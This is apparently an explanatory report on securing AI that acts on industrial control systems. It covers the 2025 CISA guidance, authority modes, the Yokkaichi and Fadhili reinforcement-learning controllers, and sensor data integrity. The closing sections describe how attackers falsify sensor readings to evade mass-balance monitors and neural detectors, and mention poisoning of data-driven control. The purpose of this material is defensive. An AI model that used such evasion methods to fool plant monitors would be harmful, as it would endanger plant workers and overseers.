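# Security and trust requirements for AI that takes actions in industrial control

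## Industrial control and the step from advice to action

Industrial control is the use of instruments and computers to keep a physical process, such as a distillation column, a water main or a bottling line, in the conditions its operators want. Engineers call this equipment operational technology (OT). The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, defines OT as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Companies have for some years used artificial intelligence (AI) around this equipment to forecast breakdowns and suggest better settings to control room staff. A few now let the AI change the settings itself, so a wrong output can move a valve. Nine government agencies addressed that step in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*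 (December 2025), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

### One tank and one valve

Picture a water tank with a pump drawing from the bottom and a valve letting water in at the top. A sensor measures the level. A controller compares that measurement with the setpoint, the level the operators want, and sends a command to an actuator, here the motor that turns the valve. The new valve position changes the level, the sensor picks up the change, and the cycle starts again. A very simple rule for the controller would be:

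valve opening = 40% + 10 × (setpoint − measured level)

If the setpoint is 60% full and the measured level is 58%, the valve opens to 60%. When the level reaches 60%, the valve returns to 40%, the opening that happens to match the pump. Industrial controllers commonly add a term for how long the error has lasted and another for how fast it is changing, which gives proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. Loops can also be nested, with one loop calculating the setpoint for the next. According to NIST, loop cycle times range from milliseconds to minutes.

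The computer that runs such a rule is often a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged machine that repeats a fixed routine called the scan: read the inputs, work through the logic using values stored from last time, write the outputs. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PLCWorld*, a test of AI-written PLC programs, put the cycle into equations. Without the terms for timing and outside conditions, they are:

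(C′, Y) = Exec(C, X)  
P′ = F(P, Y)  
X′ = H(P′)

X stands for the sensor inputs, C for the program's memory, Y for its commands and P for the real state of the plant; a prime marks the value at the next scan. Only the first line is the program. F represents physics and H represents instrumentation, and neither appears in the code, so issuing a command does not guarantee its result. Kim and colleagues describe a gripper that must hold a part before a lift raises it. The program orders the gripper to close, waits a fixed time and then orders the lift to rise. If the gripper takes slightly longer than that to close, the lift goes up empty, even though the program issued the commands in the right order.

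A refinery unit may have hundreds of loops. A distributed control system (DCS) links their controllers, sends them setpoints and collects their data. Operators watch the process and change setpoints on its screens, called the human-machine interface. A data historian stores the readings, often for years. Two further layers protect the plant when things go wrong. An interlock is fixed logic that blocks or forces an action under a stated condition, such as closing the tank's inlet valve when the tank is 90% full. A safety instrumented system (SIS) has its own sensors, logic and valves, and brings the process to a safe state when a limit is crossed. Engineers grade its functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. Plants traditionally kept the SIS physically separate from everything else, though NIST notes that some modern designs let it communicate with the control system.

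The usual way to map these systems is the Purdue model, which Theodore J. Williams and an industry consortium at Purdue University developed in the 1990s. Level 0 contains the sensors and actuators, and Level 1 contains the PLCs and other local controllers, where most interlocks run. Level 2 contains the DCS and the operator screens, which are used for local supervision. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian. Levels 4 and 5 are the company's business networks. An SIS does not fit neatly into the model because it is effectively a second, separate set of Level 0 and Level 1 equipment. Security engineers use the levels to decide which computers may communicate with each other. In a plant that follows the model, NIST recommends that firewalls block direct communication between Level 4 machines and anything at Level 2 or below.

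### Safety, security and timing

Safety and security are different properties, and either can fail alone. CISA and its partners use "safety" only for functional safety, the part of physical safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly. By security they mean the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and information systems. If a level sensor sticks and a tank overflows, safety has failed without an attacker. An intruder who copies the plant's historian data breaches security but puts nobody in physical danger. Both fail when an intruder disables a safety interlock. The two can also conflict. Locking an account after three wrong passwords is sensible in an office but dangerous at an operator's console during a process upset. NIST considers any security measure that impairs safety unacceptable.

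An AI that controls industrial equipment can issue a harmful command because it made a mistake or because someone tampered with it.

Information security programs typically rank confidentiality first, then integrity, then availability. For OT, NIST puts safety first, then availability and integrity, with confidentiality last, because the physical process continues when the computers are down. An office can reboot a mail server with little disruption, but a plant may have to schedule an outage days or weeks ahead, and a controller that restarts at the wrong moment leaves a valve in its last position while the tank keeps filling. Office systems also tolerate delay and variation in delay, while many control loops tolerate neither, so a language model that takes several seconds to respond is too slow for a loop that cycles every 50 milliseconds. NIST puts the typical life of OT components at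 10 to 15 years, compared with three to five for office equipment, and much of the older hardware lacks the memory or processing power for added security functions.

### When the logic is learned or generated

Conventional automation already acts without human approval for each action, as when the tank's controller moves the valve all day. Plants use automatic controllers partly because people may be unable to act as quickly and regularly as a process requires. The consultancy ARC Advisory Group rates plants on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, summarised in Chemical Processing's *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*. A plant can reach level 2 with ordinary PID loops and level 3 with automation that corrects known abnormal conditions within programmed limits, and neither requires AI.

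Engineers have always had control logic they can read. From the tank rule, anyone can work out before the plant starts what the valve will do at every level between empty and full. A trained neural network contains no such readable rule. Its behaviour depends on thousands or billions of numerical weights that a training program adjusted to fit data. Engineers find out what it does largely by running it on inputs and looking at the outputs, and they can never try every input.

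The model's accuracy can also decay, which engineers call drift. CISA and its partners attribute drift to data that the original training set did not represent, and say that changes to the production process can cause it. If a maintenance crew replaces the tank's inlet valve with a larger one, the proportional rule stays the same, and an engineer can see which number to retune. A model trained on the old valve keeps calculating openings for that valve, and an engineer can't find the mistake by inspecting its weights.

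Developers of large language models (LLMs) usually build in randomness, so the same input does not always give the same response. A trained controller with frozen weights generally produces the same command from the same readings. Calling both "unpredictable AI" hides this difference, which matters for testing.

An LLM can also write an ordinary PLC program, which an engineer can read and which follows the same instructions every scan, but the program may not suit the plant. Kim and colleagues had six LLMs write programs for 100 tasks and tested each program on a simulated plant under varying conditions, 473 combinations in all. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, no longer the company's newest model, completed the task in 84% of easy cases and 25% of hard ones, where independent jobs share the same equipment. Among cases whose program passed a basic check of its format and connections, 37% still ended in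 a failed task or a breach of a safety constraint.

Four workflows that added automatic verification brought no consistent improvement. In one of them, the LLM wrote both the program and the properties to check it against, and misread a sensor the same way in both. The gripper was to release the part only after the receiving device confirmed having it, which the receiver could do only after the release. The program passed its checks, but the part never moved. GPT-5.5's scores come from single attempts at synthetic tasks, without tools or feedback, so the percentages may soon be out of date. But a better model that writes its own checks could still repeat a misreading in both the program and the checks.

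### Predictive models, AI controllers and LLM agents

"AI in the plant" covers systems that differ widely in how much they can control. A predictive model estimates something, such as when a pump bearing will fail or what the tank level will be in ten minutes. It sends no commands, and a person or another program decides what to do with the estimate.

An AI controller is a trained model that calculates process adjustments from sensor data, usually for one narrow task. The best-known example runs a distillation column at ENEOS Materials in Yokkaichi, Japan, where operators had adjusted two critical valves by hand because the conventional controls could not. Chemical Processing reports that the controller ran the column for 35 days in a 2022 field test. Its developers, Yokogawa Electric and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions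 and adjusts itself according to a score. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual complaints about this method in process control: it often needs very many trials, transfers poorly from one system to another, and depends on a carefully designed score. The first complaint does not always apply, since Chemical Processing reports that the Yokogawa method needed just 30 learning trials.

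An LLM agent is a large language model that plans steps and acts by calling software tools. *PLCBench* (2026), a benchmark of what such agents can do with access to a PLC, describes a loop in which the model selects one action per turn. A surrounding program, the runner, validates and executes the action and returns an observation, which the model uses to choose its next action. The agent's input includes the history of this exchange, so the same tank reading can lead to different commands at different times, even with the randomness switched off.

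Much of the appeal of agents is that they need no large task-specific data set, but they do need the plant's diagrams, interlock lists and limits in a usable form. Vyas and colleagues supplied this information for a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor. The agents proposed recovery actions after a fault, and fixed checks tested each proposal against interlocks and operating limits before any action was taken. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that react to events in a modular production system and issue control commands through a digital twin, a software counterpart kept in sync with the equipment.

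An AI controller can at worst send bad numbers to the few valves it handles, whereas an LLM agent can do whatever its tools allow, which may include rewriting the control logic. Few plants have given agents that much access yet. In *Agentic AI in OT*, Krans and Idzikowski (2026), engineers at a firm that builds industrial control systems, put most current deployments in a first phase of monitoring and notification. They expect recommendations tested in simulation to come next, and unsupervised changes to control logic only in the longer term.

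### Advisory mode, approval mode and closed loop

How much harm an AI's error does depends heavily on what stands between its output and the equipment. In advisory mode the AI recommends and a person makes the change. In approval mode the AI prepares a command, and the software sends it only after a person accepts it. In closed loop the AI's commands reach the equipment without a person approving each one. (Control engineers also call any feedback loop "closed", so the tank's PLC was running a closed loop before any AI arrived. Here the term refers to the AI's authority.)

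In this example, the tank has a high-level alarm at 80% and an interlock that shuts the inlet at 90%. A model calculates the level setpoint from expected demand. When a flow meter sticks at a high reading, the model calculates a setpoint of 95% instead of the correct 65%.

In advisory mode, "95%" appears on a screen. An operator who knows the alarm threshold ignores the figure, and the level stays at 60%. The error takes up a minute of the operator's attention and somewhat reduces trust in the model.

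In approval mode, the command is already filled in and needs one click. An operator who looks at the number will reject the command, but one who has accepted forty sound proposals since the start of the shift may well click without checking. The effect on the water is then the same as if no person were involved.

In closed loop, the 95% goes straight to the PLC, which works correctly and so opens the valve fully and keeps it open. If full flow raises the level by one percentage point a minute, the alarm sounds after 20 minutes and the interlock shuts the valve after about 30. Nobody has a reason to look before the alarm. CISA and its partners see this danger in AI that directly influences control, where a problem can escalate before operators become aware of it. If an operator types 60% back in without first disconnecting the model, it may restore 95% the next time it runs. Only equipment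 that somebody installed, set and tested beforehand can stop the error at this point.

The speed of a process limits which modes are practical. An operator has time to consider an approval when a tank takes half an hour to reach its interlock, but not when a compressor can become unstable within a second or so. Requiring approval for the compressor would either make the AI too slow to be useful or make the approval a formality. The same AI can have different authority over different equipment, such as advising on the reactor while running the cooling water in closed loop.

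### The December 2025 guidance

CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote the guidance with the artificial intelligence security center of the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI, and the national cyber agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. BP, Australian infrastructure operators and several security vendors contributed. The 25-page document is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure. It focuses on machine learning, LLMs and AI agents, though the agencies say the advice may also suit older statistical models and rule-based automation. It does not cover fairness, bias or the misuse of AI to generate harmful content.

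The first of its four principles is to understand AI, meaning its particular risks and how developers should build it securely. The second is to consider whether AI belongs in a given OT setting at all. NSA (2025) summarized this in its announcement as integrating AI only where clear benefits outweigh the risks. The third is to establish governance and assurance, including testing. The fourth is to embed what the introduction calls "safety and security practices" and the body calls "oversight and failsafe practices". The body's wording is closer to the chapter's content, which covers monitoring, human decision points and ways to fall back when the AI fails.

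The agencies state that following the document is voluntary and that it does not override existing legal obligations. NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) has since opened a revision of the OT security guide and proposed new or expanded material on AI. In May, CISA (2026) announced joint guidance on agentic AI in general, from many of the same agencies. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) identifies it as the first cybersecurity guidance on that subject from the "Five Eyes" countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

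The December document is most informative about authority in its table of established and potential uses of AI at each Purdue level.

| Purdue level | Uses of AI that CISA and its partners list |
|---|---|
| 0, field devices | Supplying data to train models and to spot significant deviations |
| 1, local controllers | Small pre-trained models on some modern controllers, for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
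| 2, local supervision | Detecting early signs of equipment trouble and alerting operators |
| 3, site-wide supervision | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5, business networks | AI agents and LLMs that improve business workflows; analysis of combined plant and office data, including threat detection |

CISA and its partners place predictive machine learning at Levels 0 to 3 and LLMs typically at Levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data exported from the plant. Almost all the uses in their table are advisory. Only the Level 1 models come close to acting on the process, and the agencies describe even those as lightweight classifiers. The table has no separate row for an AI controller like the one at Yokkaichi, or for an LLM agent that changes setpoints, as the agents of Vyas and colleagues do in simulation. Both would work at Levels 1 and 2, well below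 the business networks where the agencies expect agents to be used.

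## How plants have given AI direct control

One of the fullest public accounts of a plant giving AI direct control of valves concerns the distillation column at Yokkaichi. It comes almost entirely from the plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, and from Yokogawa, which sells the controller, so the performance figures are the companies' own. The account is still useful because the companies described the steps they took between training the model and letting it move valves, and what they looked for at each step.

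### A job that operators did by hand

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from hydrocarbons that boil at almost the same temperature. Its heat comes partly from steam and partly from the plant's waste heat, which is cheaper but varies. Rain or a cold night can upset the balance, and if the liquid level in the column fluctuates, the product may miss its specification. Operators therefore adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which Yokogawa sponsored, is based on Sakura's talk at a Yokogawa conference.

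The plant already had PID loops and advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends setpoints to the PID loops. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a customer story, plant staff recall that they tried and failed to automate the two valves with the DCS and APC. Sakura said the team left alone any loop that PID or APC already handled well. The team wanted a task with frequent operator actions, a clear objective, useful data and a real effect on stability, quality and energy use. This choice also made fallback easy, because the people who would take over if the AI failed had been working those valves by hand until the day it started.

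METI, the Japanese industry ministry that subsidised the project, expected automation to save about 70 person-days of work a year. With eight-hour days, that is about a minute for each of the roughly 35,000 adjustments the operators made annually, so most of the financial benefit probably had to come from saving steam and improving product quality.

### How FKDPP learns a policy

The controller uses an algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP). Its developers adapted it from a method that the Nara Institute's robotics laboratory had used to train robots with many moving parts, as Yokogawa consultant Karthik Gopalakrishnan explains in Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025).

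What it learns is a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state of the process. At Yokkaichi the state consists of readings such as temperatures, feed rate and level, and the action is a pair of valve openings. During training, a simulated column supplies the next state and a score, the reward, after each action. The program searches for the policy with the highest expected total:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

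Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The program adds up future rewards because a valve movement that saves steam now may leave the level badly off target half an hour later. Yokogawa has not published the reward for this column, but a simple one might be:

reward = −(level error)² − 0.1 × steam use

Engineers choose the 0.1. If they set it too high, the policy lets the level vary too much to save steam, and if they set it too low, the policy wastes steam keeping the level steady. Takamitsu Matsubara, the Nara professor behind the algorithm, called reward design the key to reinforcement learning in Yokogawa's (2023) announcement that ENEOS had formally adopted the system. Gopalakrishnan describes penalties that grow as the policy moves away from the desired outcome. Penalties in training discourage bad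 commands but cannot block one during operation, so the column also has limits outside the model.

The rest of the algorithm's name refers to ways of learning from few trials. "Factorial" means that the method breaks a joint decision about many valves into smaller ones. Ten valves with five possible moves each have nearly ten million joint combinations but only 50 individual moves. A kernel measures how similar two states are, so the program can estimate the value of an unfamiliar state from similar ones it has already tried. Dynamic policy programming revises the policy in limited steps, so a few misleading trials do less damage. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes a close relative of FKDPP. On a commercial simulator of a vinyl acetate plant, that method performed comparably to a state-of-the-art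 controller that relied on a model of the process, without one of its own.

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning happens before installation (*Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, 2024), and running the finished policy takes little computing power. *Smart control, real impact* (Donepudi, Wicmandy and colleagues, 2025) places the computer that runs the policy at the boundary between Levels 2 and 3 of the Purdue model, where it exchanges data with the DCS through OPC, a family of communication standards for industrial equipment. In the life cycle the paper describes, FKDPP learns before deployment, and ENEOS improved its controller by installing a new version. The paper's comparison of FKDPP to an engineer who is "constantly learning" is therefore misleading. Learning before deployment is good for safety, because the policy that engineers tested is the one that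 runs.

### From simulator to closed loop

The companies began in August 2020 by building a simulator of the column from the plant's design information. They trained the policy in the simulator to test whether it could do the job, including under disturbances that nobody would create deliberately in a working plant. Because good results in a simulator are reliable only if the simulator is accurate, the next stage introduced real data.

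According to Yokogawa (2022), engineers first ran the model against past operating records to check whether its output was stable and what it would have done when problems occurred. They then fed it live readings and checked whether it remained stable, whether the product would stay within specification, and whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. The Liaison Council of Three Ministries' *Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (2021) adds that the test data covered a year of actual operation and that the design limited the model's outputs to the range allowed by the equipment's safety specifications. The first functional requirement was only that the model match what operators achieved by hand. When the model's behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear, Sakura said, the team went back to training.

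Past records, however, show only how the column responded to the operators' valve movements, so an AI can't learn from them what would have happened if it had moved the valves differently. For the following six months, operators reviewed the model's recommendations and typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. In this advisory mode, the real column responded to the AI's choices for the first time. Sakura credited the long review with reducing the risk and helping operators to understand and trust the model. The companies' published accounts do not include the share of recommendations that operators rejected, or how low it had to fall before the companies gave the model direct control.

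They then moved directly from advice to closed-loop control. The controller set the valve openings itself, so it acted more directly on the equipment than a system that only changes setpoints. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Sakura said. Rule-based limits constrained its commands, and the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active. Yokogawa vice president Kenji Hasegawa writes in Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence* that the plant's technical team had checked that the model worked correctly with those alarms and interlocks. The companies had also planned how to respond if the AI malfunctioned, and operators could stop it and return to ordinary DCS operation.

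Hasegawa writes that the target for this last stage was to run the column for at least 30 days entirely under the AI's control before a scheduled shutdown. It ran for 35 days, or 840 hours, from January 17 to February 21, 2022. Sakura reported no manual takeover and no off-specification product. At their old rate, the operators would have made about 3,400 rounds of adjustment in that time.

No operator took over from the AI during those 35 days, but a member of the plant's staff told Yokogawa that operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it was doing things with the valves that they had not thought of. The column was fine, but if operators feel they should phone someone before using the stop control, the fallback is slower than it appears.

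### Four years of routine use

The field test resumed after the shutdown, and ENEOS formally adopted the controller in March 2023. According to Sakura, it has worked for more than four years, through maintenance shutdowns and daily changes in the feed, without problems attributable to the model. In the first year, it kept working as outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C between seasons. Staff told Yokogawa that it kept the level within 5% of its target and that they hoped to narrow this to about 2%.

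ENEOS and Yokogawa report a steam saving of about 40% compared with manual control. Donepudi and colleagues, who work for Yokogawa and its subsidiary KBC, apply the figure to the steam consumption of the whole column. According to a footnote in the 2023 announcement, however, the baseline is only the steam that operators had previously used to maintain the liquid level. The comparison with manual control also does not show how much of the saving came from reinforcement learning and how much any automatic controller would have achieved by adjusting the valves more often and more consistently. The failed attempts with conventional control suggest that reinforcement learning mattered, but the companies have not published a side-by-side trial of the two.

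The accounts differ on whether the model changed. In the 2023 announcement, Yokogawa said the same model could remain in use after engineers modified the plant during a routine shutdown, and Matsubara took this as a sign of robustness. According to the customer story, a new version "with even higher stability" took over in April 2022, after the shutdown that ended the 35-day run. Perhaps the companies count a revised model as the same one. Either way, people maintained and improved the system over the four years, so its record does not prove that one frozen model can keep working after any change to the plant. Four years is also far too short to establish how often a rare, dangerous failure would occur.

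### Several controllers at Fadhili

The method has since been used on more than a pair of valves. On October 29, 2025, Yokogawa announced that several coordinated FKDPP controllers were running the acid gas removal unit at Fadhili, a gas plant in Saudi Arabia owned by the oil company Aramco. Such units wash natural gas with a solution of amines, chemicals that absorb hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide, and then use steam to drive out the absorbed gases so the solution can be reused. The unit needs enough amine and steam to keep acid gas out of the product, but any excess wastes money.

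Coordinating the controllers at Fadhili adds a difficulty that Yokkaichi did not have. When one controller changes the flow of amine, it can disturb the part of the process managed by the steam controller, whose response may disturb the first. Two controllers that work well alone can therefore keep disturbing each other. Yokogawa trained the controllers on a simulator and evaluated their reliability, then connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still applied. Aramco and Yokogawa introduced them in three phases, extending AI control section by section until it covered the core process. The stages at Yokkaichi had mainly increased the AI's authority over the same two valves, while the phases at Fadhili also increased how much of the plant it controlled.

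Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reproduces the companies' initial results of 10–15% less amine and steam, about 5% less power and significantly fewer manual interventions. A detailed evaluation was still under way at the time, according to Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* (2025). The announcement does not specify the length of the phases or the criteria for moving from one to the next. Fadhili is therefore evidence that a large operator was willing to extend this kind of control, but only early evidence of how well it works.

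### Google's data centres

Google had moved from AI advice to AI control several years earlier, in the cooling of its data centres. In 2016 its AI laboratory, DeepMind, introduced a system that recommended settings for pumps, chillers and cooling towers, which staff then applied. DeepMind reported that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. But operators found that following the advice took too much effort and supervision, and in August 2018 DeepMind announced that the AI was controlling the cooling directly at several sites. Gasparik, Gamble and Gao (2018) described the arrangement in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control*.

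Every five minutes, the system took readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect energy use. It discarded actions in which it had low confidence and chose the most efficient of those that satisfied the operators' constraints. Because the AI ran in the cloud, the data centre's local control system checked each instruction against its own constraints before carrying it out. Operators could leave AI control at any time, which returned the site to its conventional rules. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range of conditions than the equipment could handle, accepting smaller energy savings. Even so, DeepMind reported that savings rose from 12% at launch to about 30% after some nine months, as the system collected more data.

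DeepMind and Google later tried reinforcement learning in buildings they did not run. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports energy savings of about 9% and 13% in live experiments at two commercial sites with Trane, a maker of building equipment. The baselines differ too much to rank these results against Google's own, but the results are no reason to expect savings of 30%, or the 40% at Yokkaichi, wherever a similar controller is installed. Cooling is also a lower-risk place to start, because an overheated server room is expensive but does not release flammable gas.

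### Projects that remain advisory

At TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, AI advises on the operation of a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy residual oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. TotalEnergies and the automation company Honeywell began the pilot in October 2024. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) reports the results, which Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, presented at a Honeywell user conference.

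One model predicts drops in steam pressure, which can trip a compressor and shut down the plant. Klein said it warns operators 10 to 18 minutes earlier than before, which helps them decide in time which less important equipment to cut off from steam. Operators had acted on at least two of its alerts. That is a reasonable basis for continuing to show them the alerts, but two cases would be very weak evidence for letting the model cut off the steam itself.

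Two other models were each about 75% accurate. TotalEnergies dropped the one that predicted drum levels, because the decision to switch the flow from one coke drum to another also depends on conditions that the model does not cover. Klein was more positive about the other, which helps schedule the removal of coke from heater tubes. That job recurs every 28 to 30 days, which leaves time to check a prediction. A further tool uses past events and plant diagrams to suggest responses to alarms, and covers more than 300 of the coker's data points. The refinery's experts validated its guidance before operators received it, and the tool is still in an extended evaluation.

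The German chemical company Evonik is working with Siemens to develop a layer of AI functions on top of existing control systems, and is testing in pilot environments how the pieces connect. Evonik's digital chief, Henrik Hahn, told Chemical Processing's *What Does It Take to Deploy Autonomous Control in a Chemical Plant?* that new functions start in "observe/advisory modes" and then move to closed-loop action within defined safety boundaries. Evonik would prefer to validate them at a major site similar to several others it operates around the world, so that the lessons carry over. The partners have not reported closed-loop results, so the programme shows that the staged approach appeals to other companies but does not add to the evidence that it works.

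### How far this bears on LLM agents

At Yokkaichi, Fadhili and Google's data centres, each AI had a narrow task with a measurable objective, and the plant's existing protections stayed in place. At Yokkaichi and Google, the companies also say operators could return immediately to a conventional way of running the equipment. But companies have more reason to publicise successes than failures, so nobody can tell from these cases how often such projects succeed.

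None of the three controllers is an LLM agent. The reinforcement learning controllers at Fadhili are the same kind of AI controller as the one at Yokkaichi, although Yokogawa calls them "agents" and Gopalakrishnan calls the project "agentic AI".

The difference affects how well a trial can predict later behaviour. The Yokkaichi controller can only set two valve openings, so a year of plant data and six months of hand-entered settings gave engineers a fair sample of what it would do later. An LLM agent with access to the control logic could also rewrite an interlock, and engineers would learn almost nothing about how it would do that from six months of sensible setpoint advice. ENEOS can also keep its current model and go back to it if a new one performs worse. If a plant rents access to an LLM, the supplier may replace the model, and the plant would then have trial results only for the old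 one.

The staged approach does carry over to LLM agents. A plant could start an agent on advice that operators enter by hand, then grant it one tool at a time, much as Aramco extended AI control one section at a time. The obstacle is the time this takes. The work at Yokkaichi took 18 months for two valves, and Gopalakrishnan says such projects usually take one to two years. Companies are drawn to LLM agents partly because the agents can take on a new task without such a long project, but most of the 18 months at Yokkaichi went into gathering the evidence that justified closing the loop.

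## The data the AI learns from and acts on

The evidence that persuaded the companies at Yokkaichi to close the loop was reliable only if the underlying measurements were accurate. If a level sensor had read five points high throughout the plant's records, the model would have learned the error, and a test against the same records would not have revealed it.

### From the sensor to the training set

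A level sensor produces an electrical signal, which the PLC converts into a depth or a percentage for the operators' screens and the historian. Months later, an engineer exports the history, lines up the columns by time, removes values that look wrong and trains a model on the rest.

Errors first enter the data at the instrument. Nijsse, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-Attested Federated Learning*, left a water treatment plant's chemical analysers out of their training data because the baseline readings had shifted by 18 standard deviations between recordings. A model cannot distinguish such a shift from a real change in the water. Plants therefore need to keep calibration results with the readings so that engineers can correct or discard data from the affected months.

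Units and timestamps go wrong in conversion and export. If a technician replaces a flow meter that reports cubic metres per hour with one that reports litres per minute, a reading of 2.5 becomes about 42 with no change in the flow. A clock error is harder to spot than that jump. If the clock that stamps valve positions runs two minutes fast, the level can appear to rise before the valve opens, and the model learns cause and effect in the wrong order. Many data historians also save space by storing a value only when it has changed by more than a set amount, and the export program fills the gaps. This hardly matters for a slow tank, but it can erase the fast swings that are most important for training a controller.

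A well-run plant stays within a narrow operating range and records few incidents, so its historical data contains few examples of faults. Cleaning the data cannot add them. CISA and its partners warn that safety-related edge cases are difficult to capture, and want experienced operators to help build the data set. Engineers can simulate the missing faults, as they did at Yokkaichi, but the agencies advise against depending on synthetic data.

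### Records of a plant already under control

Even complete and accurate records can mislead a model because, as at Yokkaichi, they show only how the plant responded to whoever or whatever was controlling it. The simple controller described earlier opens the tank's inlet valve by ten points for every point the level falls below its setpoint. Let e be the level minus the setpoint and v the valve opening minus 40%, so that v = −10e. Suppose the valve's true effect is:

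change in level per minute = v/60

Records made under this controller fit two other formulas equally well:

change in level per minute = −e/6  
change in level per minute = −e/3 − v/60

In the first alternative, the tank level corrects itself and the valve has no effect. In the second, opening the valve lowers the level. All three give the same answer as long as v = −10e, but an AI that relied on either wrong one could empty or flood the tank as soon as it moved the valve differently. Operators' manual corrections cause the same problem. If operators always add steam when a column cools, the records link extra steam with a cold column.

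The remedy is to move the valve for reasons unrelated to the level. A model may learn more from a day of small, deliberate valve movements within safe limits than from a year of smooth operation. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (Digge, Vanelli and colleagues, 2026) assumes that engineers collect data this way, with "persistently exciting" inputs, meaning inputs varied enough that their effect can be separated from the plant's own behaviour.

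### From the sensor to a live decision

In operation, readings reach the AI within seconds or minutes, and no engineer cleans them first. The AI's input software has to convert units and scales exactly as the training program did, and it has to recognise stale values. For example, if the tank's level signal fails at 58% and the system keeps repeating that value, the controller, with a setpoint of 60%, holds the valve at 60% open. The real level climbs to 90% in about an hour and a half while the screen still shows 58%.

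The OPC communication standard can attach a timestamp and a quality status to each value. Software that screens the AI's inputs can use these to reject readings that are too old. It can also reject readings that fall outside the sensor's range or change faster than the process allows. If too few good inputs remain, it should switch the loop to fallback control. Checking values alone is not enough. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) describes an attack on intrusion detection that leaves every value intact and changes only the observations' arrival times.

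### False live readings

Much of the public evidence on falsified readings comes from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working purification plant in Singapore. *Anomaly Detection for a Water Treatment System Using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes how researchers there altered data packets before they reached the PLCs, for instance to report a tank level as lower than it was. A falsely low reading can keep a pump filling a tank that is already full. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack in which the researchers fixed a level reading at 700 mm while a pump drained the tank for 20 minutes.

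A flow meter can expose that deception, because water that leaves a tank must lower its level:

cross-section × change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time

A pump removes 1.8 m³ an hour from a tank with a cross-section of 2 m² and a closed inlet. In 20 minutes it removes 0.6 m³, so the level should fall by 300 mm.

| Readings over 20 minutes | Inflow | Outflow | Change in level | Water unaccounted for |
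|---|---|---|---|---|
| All true | 0 | 1.8 m³/h | −300 mm | 0 |
| Level falsified | 0 | 1.8 m³/h | 0 | 0.6 m³ |
| Level and outflow falsified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mismatch in the second row shows that something is wrong but does not identify the faulty instrument, since a bad flow meter could produce the same numbers. The sensible response is to stop the AI from using the level reading until someone has checked the tank.

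Instruments are never exact, so the check needs a tolerance. In *BALLAST*, Mogollon-Gutierrez, Homaei and colleagues (2026) ran a mass-balance monitor beside a learned model of SWaT and allowed a mismatch of 0.35 m³ an hour. The frozen reading in the example is five times over that limit. But in the same 2 m² tank, a falsification just under the limit could hide a level change of about 175 mm every hour. *BALLAST* suggests also comparing the level with a running total of the flows, which would catch a slow falsification sooner, although small meter errors would add up in that total.

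The third row passes the balance check because the attacker has falsified both instruments. A second rule, that a running pump should produce roughly its normal flow, might still catch the attack, because a pump status of "on" contradicts an outflow of zero. The attacker must then also falsify the pump status, and perhaps the level in the next tank, which receives the water. Mogollon-Gutierrez and colleagues accept that their monitor would miss an attacker who altered sensor readings and command logs together. For whole water networks, *Breaking the Flow and the Bank* (2025) formulates the attack as an optimisation problem of finding small changes to pressure, flow and demand readings that still satisfy the mass and energy balances. Learned detectors may take less effort to fool. *Out of Sync, Out of Sight* cites work by Zizzo and colleagues, who hid real attacks on SWaT from a neural network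 by falsifying an average of 2.87 of 12 monitored sensors.

The second instrument therefore has to be physically independent of the first. If both meters report through the same PLC, an intruder there can change both readings. A separately wired meter or a gauge that someone reads by eye is much harder to tamper with in the same attack. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against alternative sensors, including their own senses. Plants can also compare the historian's copy of a reading with the controller's own value. *Recovering Process Variables from Industrial Network Traffic via Search-Based Optimization* (2026) tests "split-view" attacks, in which the supervisory records look normal but the control-level values do not. An AI that reads only the historian would miss the difference.

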